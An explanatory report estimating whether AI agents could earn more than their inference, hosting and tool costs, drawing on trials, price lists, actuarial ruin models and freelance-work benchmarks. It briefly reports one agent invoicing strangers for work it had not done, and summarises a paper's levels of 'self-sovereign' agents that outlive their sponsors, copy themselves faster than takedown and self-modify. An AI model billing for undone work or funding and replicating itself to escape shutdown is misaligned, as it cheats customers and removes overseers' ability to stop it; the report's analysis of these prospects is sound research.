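# Whether AI agents could earn more than they cost to run

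## What it means for an agent to pay its own way

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account, so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. Its main running cost is usually inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. Providers bill inference by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one, and they charge more for the text that comes out of the model than for the text that goes in. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* gives the July 2026 prices of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with 90 percent off for input that the provider has already processed and stored. An operator can avoid per-token prices by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters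 anyone may download, but then has to pay for the hardware.

At present a person or firm, here called the sponsor, nearly always pays these bills, and the agent stops when the sponsor stops paying. An agent that covered the bills from its own earnings could keep running after its operator had lost interest or disappeared, even if nobody had decided that it should.

### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition as an inequality. An agent funds itself when

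E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week. Expected revenue is the average of all possible revenues, weighted by their probabilities. The right side is the operating cost over the same period, which has five parts.

- C_inf is inference, whether the agent buys it by the token or rents the graphics processors.
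- C_tool is the price of outside tools, including other AI models that the agent calls as a service.
- C_cloud is the rent of servers and storage.
- C_tx is transaction fees. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency fees in mind, but a card processor's cut belongs here too. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, puts the usual minimum at 30 cents plus a percentage, which takes more than 30 percent of a one-dollar sale.
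- C_retry is the waste from failures and repeated attempts.

Retry cost is easy to count twice, since a failed attempt consists mostly of inference. If one attempt at a job costs $4 and customers accept and pay for two attempts in five, then five attempts cost $20 and yield two paid jobs. Each accepted job therefore costs $10, of which $4 is inference for the successful attempt and $6 is retry cost. In general, the cost per accepted job is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate.

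The inequality has no separate term for human labour, but *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents spend a limited budget, counts calling in a person as an expensive action, alongside tokens and tool charges. If an agent needs a person to get it past a login page, that person's labour is a cost, no matter who bears it.

Qu and colleagues define four levels based on this condition. At Level 1, the agent depends on a sponsor, who supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and who can end the run by revoking a password. An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds, buys its own services and meets the inequality. It still runs on a particular host or through an account tied to someone's identity, so the host can shut it down however much money it holds. Level 3 adds the ability to copy itself faster than the copies can be taken down, and Level 4 adds the ability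 to modify itself. An agent could therefore pay its own way for years without being hard to switch off.

### What the sponsor's bill leaves out

Agents described as running a business alone generally have a good deal of help. Xu argues that every action of a present-day agent ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Running Unattended openly describes this help in *A business with nobody at the desk*. A person set up the accounts, handed over a prepaid card with $100 on it and left the agent 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. On day 2 the site reported $0 in revenue and $0 in spending, although the model had been running in scheduled sessions that somebody else was paying for.

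Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which the sponsor gave the agent unlimited tokens, a dedicated Mac mini, an email address, bank access and a finished app already on sale. The agent's cash fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, but the headline loss was $447. Inference presumably accounts for much of the difference. The agent's 320.7 million input tokens would have cost about $1,600 at The Decoder's list price, or about $160 if the discount for stored text had applied to all of them. The agent also had unpaid help from the founder of a patients' forum, who agreed to post for it when a bot check kept it off the site.

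A fair account charges the agent for all of this at the price it would pay without the sponsor. It counts hardware at its rental price. It counts set-up work by the hour and spreads that cost over the time the agent is likely to run. It counts rescues when they happen, and it records seed money as an opening balance, not as revenue.

Two figures in Blockport's *LLM ‘inference tax’ erodes retail Solana bot gains* show how much difference this makes. Agent37, a vendor, described crypto-trading agents that made roughly $2 a day from trading while their model calls cost about $10 a day. These are a seller's round numbers, but they are good enough for an illustration. The server and set-up lines below are assumptions added to complete the ledger.

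| Line | Dollars a day | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trading profit | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Model calls | −10.00 | −8.00 |
| Rented server (assumed) | −0.50 | −8.50 |
| Set-up: 10 hours at $30, spread over 300 days (assumed) | −1.00 | −9.50 |

If the sponsor pays for everything below the first line, the trading account grows by $2 a day and the agent looks modestly successful. With all four lines counted, the agent breaks even only if the model bill falls from $10 to 50 cents.

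Inference was also most of the cost in a larger trial. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had 72 hours and $300 to make money. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that the agents ran up $2,833.35 in model costs and spent $359.80 from their bank accounts. Their bank balances therefore left out 89 percent of what they cost.

### What counts as income

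Revenue means money that a customer has paid and that the agent can spend. The seven agents invoiced strangers for $12,431, nearly all of it billed by one model for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided every invoice, and revenue was zero. Money that an agent pays out and gets back does not count either. In the earlier 24-hour trial, for example, the agent set up a $99.50 campaign that rewarded testers for buying its product.

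Published totals for the "agent economy" need the same care. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money*, in a snapshot dated December 2026, values 30 days of calls to 96,056 online services for agents at $74,931. It warns that this figure is the number of calls multiplied by list price, not settled revenue. Even if every caller had paid in full, the average would be 78 cents per service for the month. Profits in simulations should be reported separately from both list-price totals and settled revenue, because a simulated customer cannot withhold real money, dispute a charge or report the seller to the payment company.

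It also matters whether the income recurs. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents with their own crypto wallets rely on a single source of money, typically the issue of a meme coin, a token whose price depends on little besides attention. Suppose such an agent receives $5,000 once and costs $10 a day to run. It can run for 500 days, but it has not met the break-even condition for any period after the first. In effect, the coin's buyers are sponsoring it. A sounder estimate would count the windfall as part of the opening balance and use only what the agent earns in an ordinary week as income.

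Successful runs also attract more notice than failed ones. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka bahiste çuvalladı* reports a test in which AI models bet on English league football. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 34 percent in its first attempt and lost its whole stake in the second, an average loss of 33 percent. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 11 percent on average. Some agents will succeed by chance alone. If 100 agents each have an even chance of ending any given week ahead, about three of them will be ahead five weeks running. The break-even condition therefore concerns the expected revenue of an agent chosen before the results are known. For someone who launches many agents, the costs of the failures count against the winner's revenue.

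### How a profitable agent can still go broke

An agent that meets the inequality can still run out of money, because costs arrive steadily while payments come at irregular intervals. Once its account is empty, it cannot keep running until the next payment. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency tied to the price of computing, defines an agent's treasury as the previous balance plus revenue minus operating cost, and notes that an agent without a paid-up token budget is effectively offline.

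Actuaries have long studied this situation as the dual risk model. *On dual risk models with proportional gains and dependencies* (Dimitriou, 2024) describes it as a company with a fixed expense rate and occasional income of random size. *Ruin and dividend measures in the renewal dual risk model* (Alcoforado, Bergel and colleagues, 2021) states that a company that receives no payments fails after a time equal to its reserve divided by its expense rate, and that a company whose expected income does not exceed its expenses is certain to fail eventually, whatever its reserve. The inequality of Qu and colleagues allows revenue to equal cost, but an agent with irregular income that exactly breaks even on average will eventually run out of money.

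For an agent with a surplus, Zhu (2023), in *A delayed dual risk model*, gives the standard result. If payments arrive at random at a constant average rate, the probability of ever running out is

P(ruin) = e^(−αx)

where x is the starting reserve and α depends on costs and payments. When the payments follow an exponential distribution (many small ones, a few large), α = λ/ρ − ν, with λ the number of payments per day, ρ the daily cost and 1/ν the average payment. The same expression can be rearranged into something easier to use: α is the surplus as a fraction of cost, divided by the average payment.

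An agent that costs $10 a day and earns $15 a day on average has an expected profit of $5 a day, or 50 percent of its costs. The expected profit is the same whether the agent receives an average of $30 every two days, as in the first case below, or an average of $300 every twenty days, as in the second.

| Starting reserve | Ruin risk, $30 payments | Ruin risk, $300 payments |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 43% | 92% |
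| $100 | 19% | 85% |
| $200 | 4% | 72% |

The first agent needs about $180, or 18 days of costs, to bring the risk down to 5 percent. The second needs about $1,800. A thin margin also raises the amount needed. If the agent with $30 payments earned $11 a day instead of $15, it would need about $900 to keep the risk at 5 percent.

Late payment increases the risk of ruin. Zhu's paper deals with income that arrives after the work that produced it. When the reserve is large, the delay has the effect of reducing it by the average number of days' delay multiplied by the daily cost. If a platform holds each payment for five days on average, the first agent's $180 protects it about as well as $130 would without the delay, and its risk of ruin rises from 5 percent to about 11 percent.

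The model assumes the same cost every day, which makes staying solvent look harder than it is. An agent that is low on funds can pause calls to its language model and pay only for a cheap server until a payment comes in. Pausing helps if the agent is already owed money, but much less if it has to work to find its next customer.

### A near prospect with little evidence behind it

Qu and colleagues call agents at the top of the ladder "self-sovereign agents" and describe them as "a near-term possibility that demands proactive analysis". Their case rests mainly on parts that already exist: crypto wallets that need no proof of identity, model and cloud services that accept crypto, and agents that can do some paid work. This shows that an agent could receive and spend money, but not that it would have any left over.

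The paper finds "limited evidence" that agents can sustain themselves economically over extended periods in realistic settings. It first cites the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, as a sign that agents can do such work, and later as a sign of how rarely they finish it properly, with a reported success rate of 2.5 percent. Models have improved since then, but the figure was part of the evidence when the authors made their claim. The paper's other example of earnings is a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week, or at most 10 cents a post. The paper also cites an operating cost of about one dollar an hour for a cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, under certain configurations. Running continuously at that rate costs $168 a week, which would leave the blogging agent $32 for everything else if it kept earning $200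 a week.

Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-funding is too difficult by arguing that an agent could fund itself through a narrow line of work or intermittent periods of profit. They add that falling costs will widen the range of both. A narrow line of work does seem sufficient, since the inequality does not depend on how the revenue arises. Intermittent profit is more demanding than it sounds, because the agent has to cover its costs from its reserve between profitable periods. Qu and colleagues give no date and no estimate of the surplus in any line of work, and they note that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together.

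## Pricing an hour of an agent's operation

An agent-hour is one hour of clock time with one agent running. Its price depends mostly on how many tokens the agent reads and writes in that time:

inference cost per hour = (N × p_new + K × p_cached + W × p_out) ÷ 1,000,000

N is the number of input tokens that are new to the provider. K is the number of input tokens that the provider processed for an earlier call and stored in a cache. W is the number of tokens the model writes. Each p is the list price per million tokens of the corresponding type.

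Fees for tools and servers are extra but usually small. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists 8 cents an hour for hosting a running agent session and $10 per 1,000 web searches. OpenAI charges the same for searches and the equivalent of 9 cents an hour for its smallest hosted container. Hosting an agent that makes 20 searches an hour, including the search fees, would therefore cost about 30 cents an hour.

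Token counts are harder to estimate than prices. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. It costs 70.5 cents, or 52.5 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. Agents left to run alone read far more. The agent in Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour trial took in 13.4 million tokens an hour, about 270 times as many as in Anthropic's example.

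### Why agents read so much

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Whenever an agent runs a command or opens a web page, its software has to call the model again and send the whole record of the job so far: the instructions, the tool descriptions, and everything the model has written or the tools have returned. The fiftieth call therefore includes the results of the previous 49.

If the record starts at S tokens and each call adds d more, then n calls read a total of

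nS + d × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so an agent that works twice as long on one unbroken record reads up to four times as much. Bottleneck Labs' agent made 1,129 tool calls in its day, which works out at about 284,000 input tokens per tool call, or more than 200,000 words of English.

Caching keeps this affordable because cached input costs a tenth of the normal price or less. Even at that discount, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes cache reads as "a large share of the cost" of long-running agents.

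### A worked hour

Suppose an agent makes 60 model calls in an hour, and its record starts at 20,000 tokens. This starting size is plausible because Anthropic's browser tools alone add about 6,600 tokens of definitions. Each call adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. The figure for tools is modest, since Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. By the formula above, the agent reads 4.74 million tokens in the hour, all but 138,000 of which it has already read in earlier calls.

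Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model since November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens of input, $40 of output and 20 cents of cached input, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The calculation below adds Anthropic's usual 25 percent surcharge for writing new text to the cache. Any company with the hardware can run an open-weight model and set its own price. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists one host's prices for a Chinese model as $1.32 per million tokens of input, $3.96 of output and 13 cents of cached input, though the host warns that it has limited capacity for immediate answers.

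| | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 138,000 | $1.38 | $0.18 |
| Cached input | 4,602,000 | $0.92 | $0.60 |
| Output | 30,000 | $1.20 | $0.12 |
| **Total for the hour** | | **$3.50** | **$0.90** |
| Total without caching | | $39.12 | $6.38 |

Input makes up two-thirds of the Fable bill and 87 percent of the DeepSeek bill, so the price of cached input matters a good deal, although announcements usually lead with the other two prices. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same $8 and $40 prices as Fable 5.2, but Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* gives its cached price as 40 cents. If OpenAI applied the same surcharge for new text, the example hour would cost $4.42 on Astra, about a quarter more than on Fable.

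An hour also costs more if the agent never clears its record. In the eighth hour of the same job, each call would send between 860,000 and 978,000 tokens, close to Fable 5.2's one-million-token limit, and the hour's 60 calls would cost $13.40. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* gives V4 Pro a limit of the same size, and its eighth hour would cost $7.43. Fable 5.2 costs about four times as much as V4 Pro in the first hour but less than twice as much in the eighth, because cached input becomes most of the cost for both models and their cached prices are fairly close. OpenAI also doubles its input prices for long records on several models. An agent that replaced its record with a short summary every hour would keep its hourly cost near that of the first hour, but it might lose information it needed later.

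Idle time can be expensive too. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. If an agent with a 140,000-token record wakes every ten minutes to check its inbox, the cache has expired, and caching the record again costs $1.40. Six checks cost $8.40, more than an hour of steady work at that stage. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage at twice the input price, which would cut the cost of the six checks to about $2.40. Starting each check with a fresh 20,000-token record would cost 20 cents a time, or $1.20 an hour.

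Half-price batch processing is little use to an agent because each call depends on the result of the previous one. Doubleword's batch service returns answers within 24 hours, so a chain of 60 calls could take up to 60 days.

Any estimate of an agent's hourly cost needs a date because model prices change. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent on 30 July, 34 days after announcing the model (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). TecAdmin reports that the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double at the end of November, when an introductory offer expired.

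### Renting the hardware instead

An operator who runs an open-weight model on rented graphics processors (GPUs) pays for the hour whether or not the processors are doing anything. The cost per token then depends on the rent, on throughput (how many tokens per second the hardware can produce for all its users together) and on the share of time that the hardware is busy:

cost per million tokens written = hourly rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × busy share)

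Rental prices vary widely for the same chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, an older but still common processor, rented for $2.74 an hour in a mid-October index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found hourly rates from $1.49 to $6.98. Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time cost $5.97 an hour. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

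A server with eight H100s costs $21.92 an hour at the transaction price. If it can write 1,000 tokens per second across all its users while also handling their input, a million written tokens cost $6.09 when the server is always busy and $61 when it is busy a tenth of the time. The throughput is an assumption for illustration, and the real figure depends on the model, the length of the records and the software.

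In the worked hour, the DeepSeek agent's 30,000 written tokens and all their input cost 90 cents, or $30 per million written tokens. Renting a server is cheaper only if it is busy more than about 20 percent of the time, which would take about 25 such agents. A single agent would use less than 1 percent of the server, and the hour would cost $21.92 instead of 90 cents. A faster server would not reduce that cost, because the rent would be the same. Even with a model small enough to run on one H100, renting for a single agent would cost $2.74 an hour.

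A provider can spread its rent over many customers and tune its software for high throughput. OpenAI says it gets more output from the same hardware through load balancing, caching and changes to low-level code. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily GPU prices per hour and per million output tokens, which should make the two ways of buying easier to compare.

Availability can matter as much as price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity was sold out across all GPU types in early 2026. One-year contracts for an H100 were available in March at $2.35 an hour, or about $20,600 for the year, a commitment that few owners would accept from an agent with a few hundred dollars. H100 rents have also risen 35 percent above their January level, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher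 Overnight*.

### What real agents have cost

Three trials give a bill to set against the arithmetic. All of them used commercial models and had a sponsor who paid for inference.

| Trial | Inference bill | Agent-hours | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent for a day | about $347 (inferred) | 24 | about $14.50 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents for 72 hours | $2,833 | at most 504 | at least $5.60 |
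| Andon Market, one agent for five months | about $20,000 | about 3,650 | about $5.50 |

The first bill is inferred by subtracting the cash that the agent spent from the trial's headline loss. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5 per million tokens of new input and 50 cents per million tokens of cached input. Ignoring output, a bill of $347 for 320.7 million tokens is consistent with those prices if about 87 percent of the tokens were cached. If OpenAI billed every call at double rates for long records, the share would have to be about 99 percent. Because the agent lost three hours when its computer ran out of memory, each working hour cost about $16.50.

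The seven agents cost at least $5.60 an hour. The figure is a minimum because Bottleneck Labs stopped some of them early. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of their time, and one slept for more than 40 hours at a stretch. Even so, they made more tool calls per hour than the agent in the one-day trial: 27,053 in total, or about 54 per agent-hour, against 47. They were cheaper per hour because each call cost about 10 cents instead of 31. Shorter records and cheaper models are likelier explanations for the difference than inactivity.

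The published token counts for the seven agents do not match their bill. Bottleneck Labs reports 274 million input tokens and 7.2 million output tokens. At those counts, the bill averages about $10 per million tokens, twice Sol's price for uncached input. The input count also works out to only about 10,000 tokens per tool call, hardly more than the tool definitions and instructions would take up. It probably leaves out cached tokens. Pricing the published totals at Sol's list prices gives about $1,600, more than 40 percent below the actual bill.

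The start-up Andon Labs has had an agent run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. According to etailment, the agent was told to work around the clock, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 after some five months, or about $4,000 a month. The total and the number of months are both round figures, so an hourly cost calculated from them could easily be a dollar too high or too low.

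Someone else paid for these agents' tokens, so they had little reason to economise. An agent with a cheaper model and a shorter record could cost less, as the 90-cent example shows. Qu and colleagues cite a figure of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, which is therefore possible for light work but is the vendor's own claim. For a frontier model working without supervision, $5 an hour is a reasonable round number, and $15 is possible.

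### From an hour to an accepted job

An agent that works on a job for four hours at $5 an hour costs $20 per attempt. Dividing by the success rate gives $40 per accepted job if customers accept half the attempts, and $800 at the 2.5 percent that Qu and colleagues quote for freelance projects. Cutting the hourly price by 20 percent would save $160 of that $800, while raising the success rate to 5 percent would save $400.

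The calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. If the agent could recognise a hopeless job after one hour and drop it, each failure would cost $5, and the cost per accepted job would be

cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − p)/p

where p is the success rate. At 2.5 percent, there are 39 failures for each success, and the cost falls from $800 to $215. At 50 percent, it falls from $40 to $25. Early recognition therefore matters most for the least reliable agents, which may also be the worst at it. In the other direction, some failures cost more than the tokens spent on them, because the customer asks for revisions, demands a refund or leaves a bad review.

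### Do longer jobs cost more per hour?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, measures an agent's cost per hour of human work. He uses the 50 percent time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports for each model. This is the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Ord divides the model's cost for a task of that length by the time horizon. Comparing his figures with the costs per agent-hour above requires knowing how fast the agent works. For example, an agent that costs $5 per clock hour and does an hour of human work in 15 minutes costs $1.25 per hour of human work.

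Ord used a METR chart showing how long a task each model could complete at each level of spending. On each model's curve, he looked for the point with the lowest cost per human hour, which he calls the sweet spot. Past that point, cost rises faster than task length. METR's total spending was unsuitable for this estimate because METR keeps running each model until extra computing stops helping, and sometimes for much longer.

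At the task lengths where each model was cheapest per hour, costs ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Since o3 fails half of those 90-minute tasks, one success would cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer.

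Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, and he calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The evidence is weaker than the dollar figures suggest, because he had only a handful of models and did not plot their costs against release dates. The prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimates, and he thinks the true costs could be several times lower. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The shape of the curves is more useful than the dollar figures to someone pricing an agent today. The same model can be cheap on short tasks but cost more than a person on tasks near the limit of its ability.

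Failures raise an agent's cost per success more steeply as jobs get longer. *Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model revised after a comment from Ord, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length. The agent's cost per success then grows exponentially, while a human's cost grows in proportion to the hours worked. Suppose the chance halves every four hours and the agent costs $5 to run for each hour the job would take a human. A four-hour job then costs $40 per success, an eight-hour job $160 and a sixteen-hour job $1,280. A person at $50 an hour would charge $200, $400 and $800, so the agent is cheaper only for jobs of up to about 13 hours. *Agent economics* concludes that lower prices alone cannot meaningfully shift this limit. That seems too strong, because a tenfold price cut would double the limit in this example, though doubling it again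 would take a further hundredfold cut.

Such comparisons assume a constant human wage, so that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* finds this implausible. If customers pay more per hour for a long, complete piece of work than for fragments of it, higher costs per hour could still be worth paying. This objection concerns what customers pay, not Ord's cost estimates. An agent that has to cover its own bills also does not need to work at the limit of its ability. It can take the jobs with the largest gap between price and cost, which may be much shorter than the longest ones it can do.

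## Estimating income from freelance and professional work

Freelance platforms are an obvious place for an agent to look for income. Clients describe a job online, receive the result as files and pay by the job. For each hour it runs, an agent that works this way can expect to earn

(h × s × P × (1 − f) − b) ÷ (t_bid + h × t_job)

Here h is the hire rate, the share of bids that win the job, and s is the success rate, the share of jobs won that the client accepts and pays for. P is the price of the job, f is the platform's commission and b is its charge for placing a bid. A bid takes t_bid hours and a job takes t_job hours. The agent breaks even if the result is at least its operating cost per hour. The formula already accounts for failed attempts because it includes the hours spent on every job won, whether or not the client accepts the work.

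In this example, an agent writes reports priced at $200 each. The other figures are assumptions. Clients accept 40 percent of the agent's reports. The platform keeps 10 percent of the price and charges $2 a bid. A bid takes six minutes, a report takes four hours, and the agent wins one bid in 20.

The agent then spends $40 on bids for each job it wins. The job brings in $72 on average after commission and rejections, which leaves $32 for six hours of bidding and writing, or $5.33 an hour. If the agent costs $5 an hour to run, it makes a $2 profit on the job. It would earn $10.40 an hour if it won one bid in ten. If it won one in 40, the bid charges alone would exceed its pay.

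Setting income equal to cost gives the lowest hire rate at which the agent breaks even:

h = (b + c × t_bid) ÷ (s × P × (1 − f) − c × t_job)

where c is the operating cost per hour. In the example, this is $2.50 divided by $52, or 4.8 percent. The $52 is what the agent gains on average from a job once a client has hired it. If that amount is zero or negative, no hire rate is high enough.

Researchers have measured success rates with some care, but none of the tests described below measured hire rates, because the organisers assigned the agents their work.

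### Would a client accept the work?

The 2.5 percent success rate that Qu and colleagues cite comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on 240 real freelance projects that human professionals had already completed. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project came with the brief, the input files, the finished work, and the professional's own report of its price and the time it took. The median price was $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours. Together, the projects cost $143,991, or between $20 and $25 per hour of human work.

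Human evaluators compared the agent's files with the professional's. They judged whether the agent's work met the brief at least as well and a "reasonable client" would therefore accept it as the commissioned work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, three evaluators judged each project and the majority decided. The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time.

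This standard may be stricter than a real client's. The freelancers who supplied the projects had completed 89 earlier jobs on average, and a client with a small budget might accept lower-quality work. In other respects the test is easier than real freelance work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and the agents never had to negotiate a price or handle a request for changes.

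When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for the same model. The latest scores come from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), which puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 percent.

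The table shows what these scores would mean for the $200 job, with all the other assumptions unchanged.

| Agent or model | Success rate | Average pay per job won | Hire rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $4.50 | cannot break even |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $28.44 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (November 2026) | 21.3% | $38.34 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | $74.34 | 4.6% |
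| An agent that never failed | 100% | $180.00 | 1.6% |

In 2025, an agent with the best available score would have lost money even if every client had hired it. A year later, the same job could be profitable if the agent won about one bid in 22.

Better models account for only part of the rise. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor where the job needed one. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tended to overrate their own output. That tendency also makes it harder for an agent to save money by dropping jobs early when it can't complete them.

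A self-funding agent would have to pay for all of this, and the $20 per attempt assumed in the table may be too little. The Center for AI Safety set its spending limit at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, so that most projects would finish without reaching it. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost $949. Even at Fable 5.2's success rate, an attempt at a $200 job would earn $74 on average, less than half of the $150 limit.

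More expensive jobs could support that spending. The average project in the test cost about $600. (Mazeika and colleagues give $633, but their total divided by the 240 projects is $600.) At 41.3 percent and after commission, a job at that price would bring in $223 on average. After a $150 attempt, the agent would have $73 left and would need to win only 3.4 percent of its bids to break even.

This assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, and the evidence is mixed. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human completion time increased. *Agent economics* assumes that they fall, which may still be right for coding, where the Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI. Scale AI, the data company that helped to build the test, reported that the best agent at launch completed 2.5 percent of the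 projects but only 1.2 percent by value, "earning" $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Those figures rest on six completed projects, too few to show a pattern. The agent's average income was $7.17 for each project attempted, against a spending limit of $30.

An agent that chose jobs it does well could beat its average score. Scale Labs found that the early successes were mostly in sound effects and other audio work, logos and advertisements, report writing, and looking up data. Work with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house, was much harder. Welingelichte Kringen adds that agents also often fail at programming jobs.

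The Center for AI Safety has described the top score as doubling every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage cannot keep doubling for long. One more doubling would take Fable 5.2 to about 83 percent and lower the hire rate needed on the $200 job from 4.6 to about 1.9 percent.

### Higher scores on expert tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports far better results with models from the same period. The benchmark, which OpenAI published, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including financial analysts, social workers and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average.

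For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated 47.6 percent of the files from Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, as good as the human's or better. Some models had a recognisable style, so the comparison was not perfectly blind. The score dates from 2025, and OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly until then, so 47.6 percent is better treated as a minimum for current models than as an estimate.

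Both tests count how often the model's work is at least as good as a professional's, yet the top scores in 2025 were 47.6 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval consists largely of office work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of animation, architecture and audio. GDPval's instructions also contain everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context, performance fell. An agent on a freelance platform would have to work from whatever brief the client wrote, although it could ask questions.

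*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of both benchmarks by two Epoch AI researchers, describes the tasks as too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions. An agent looking for freelance income only needs to find enough self-contained jobs, but a client who can write a complete brief for such a job can often give it to a model directly.

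Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A score of 65 percent would not necessarily earn 65 percent of the pay, because a client may reject a job that is two-thirds finished and pay nothing.

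Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task by multiplying the expected hours by the median wage for the occupation. That is roughly what an employer pays for the time, but nobody had offered that amount for the finished work. SWE-Lancer, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, used the actual prices of more than 1,400 Upwork software jobs, worth $1 million in total, and credited a model with the price of each job it completed. However, clients had set those prices for human freelancers, and the model did not have to compete for the jobs.

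### How ClawWork arrives at $1,500 an hour

HKUDS's *ClawWork*, a simulation that a research group at the University of Hong Kong released in February 2026, turns the 220 GDPval tasks into an income. Each agent starts with $10, and the simulation deducts the cost of its tokens and web searches. For each task, the agent receives

payment = quality score × estimated hours × hourly wage

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores the quality of the work from 0 to 1. A GPT model also estimates the hours, and the wage comes from US government statistics. The average task is worth $259.

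The leading agent, which used the Chinese model Qwen3.5-Plus, finished with $19,916 after spending $8.70. HKUDS puts the agent's pay rate at $2,285 an hour and advertises that the strongest models earn a "$1,500+/hr equivalent salary".

These rates depend mainly on speed. The leading agent's average quality score was 61.6 percent, so an average task would have earned it about $160. Its total income corresponds to about 125 such tasks in 8.7 hours, or one every four minutes. For each task, the simulation credited it with 61.6 percent of what a person would earn for several hours' work.

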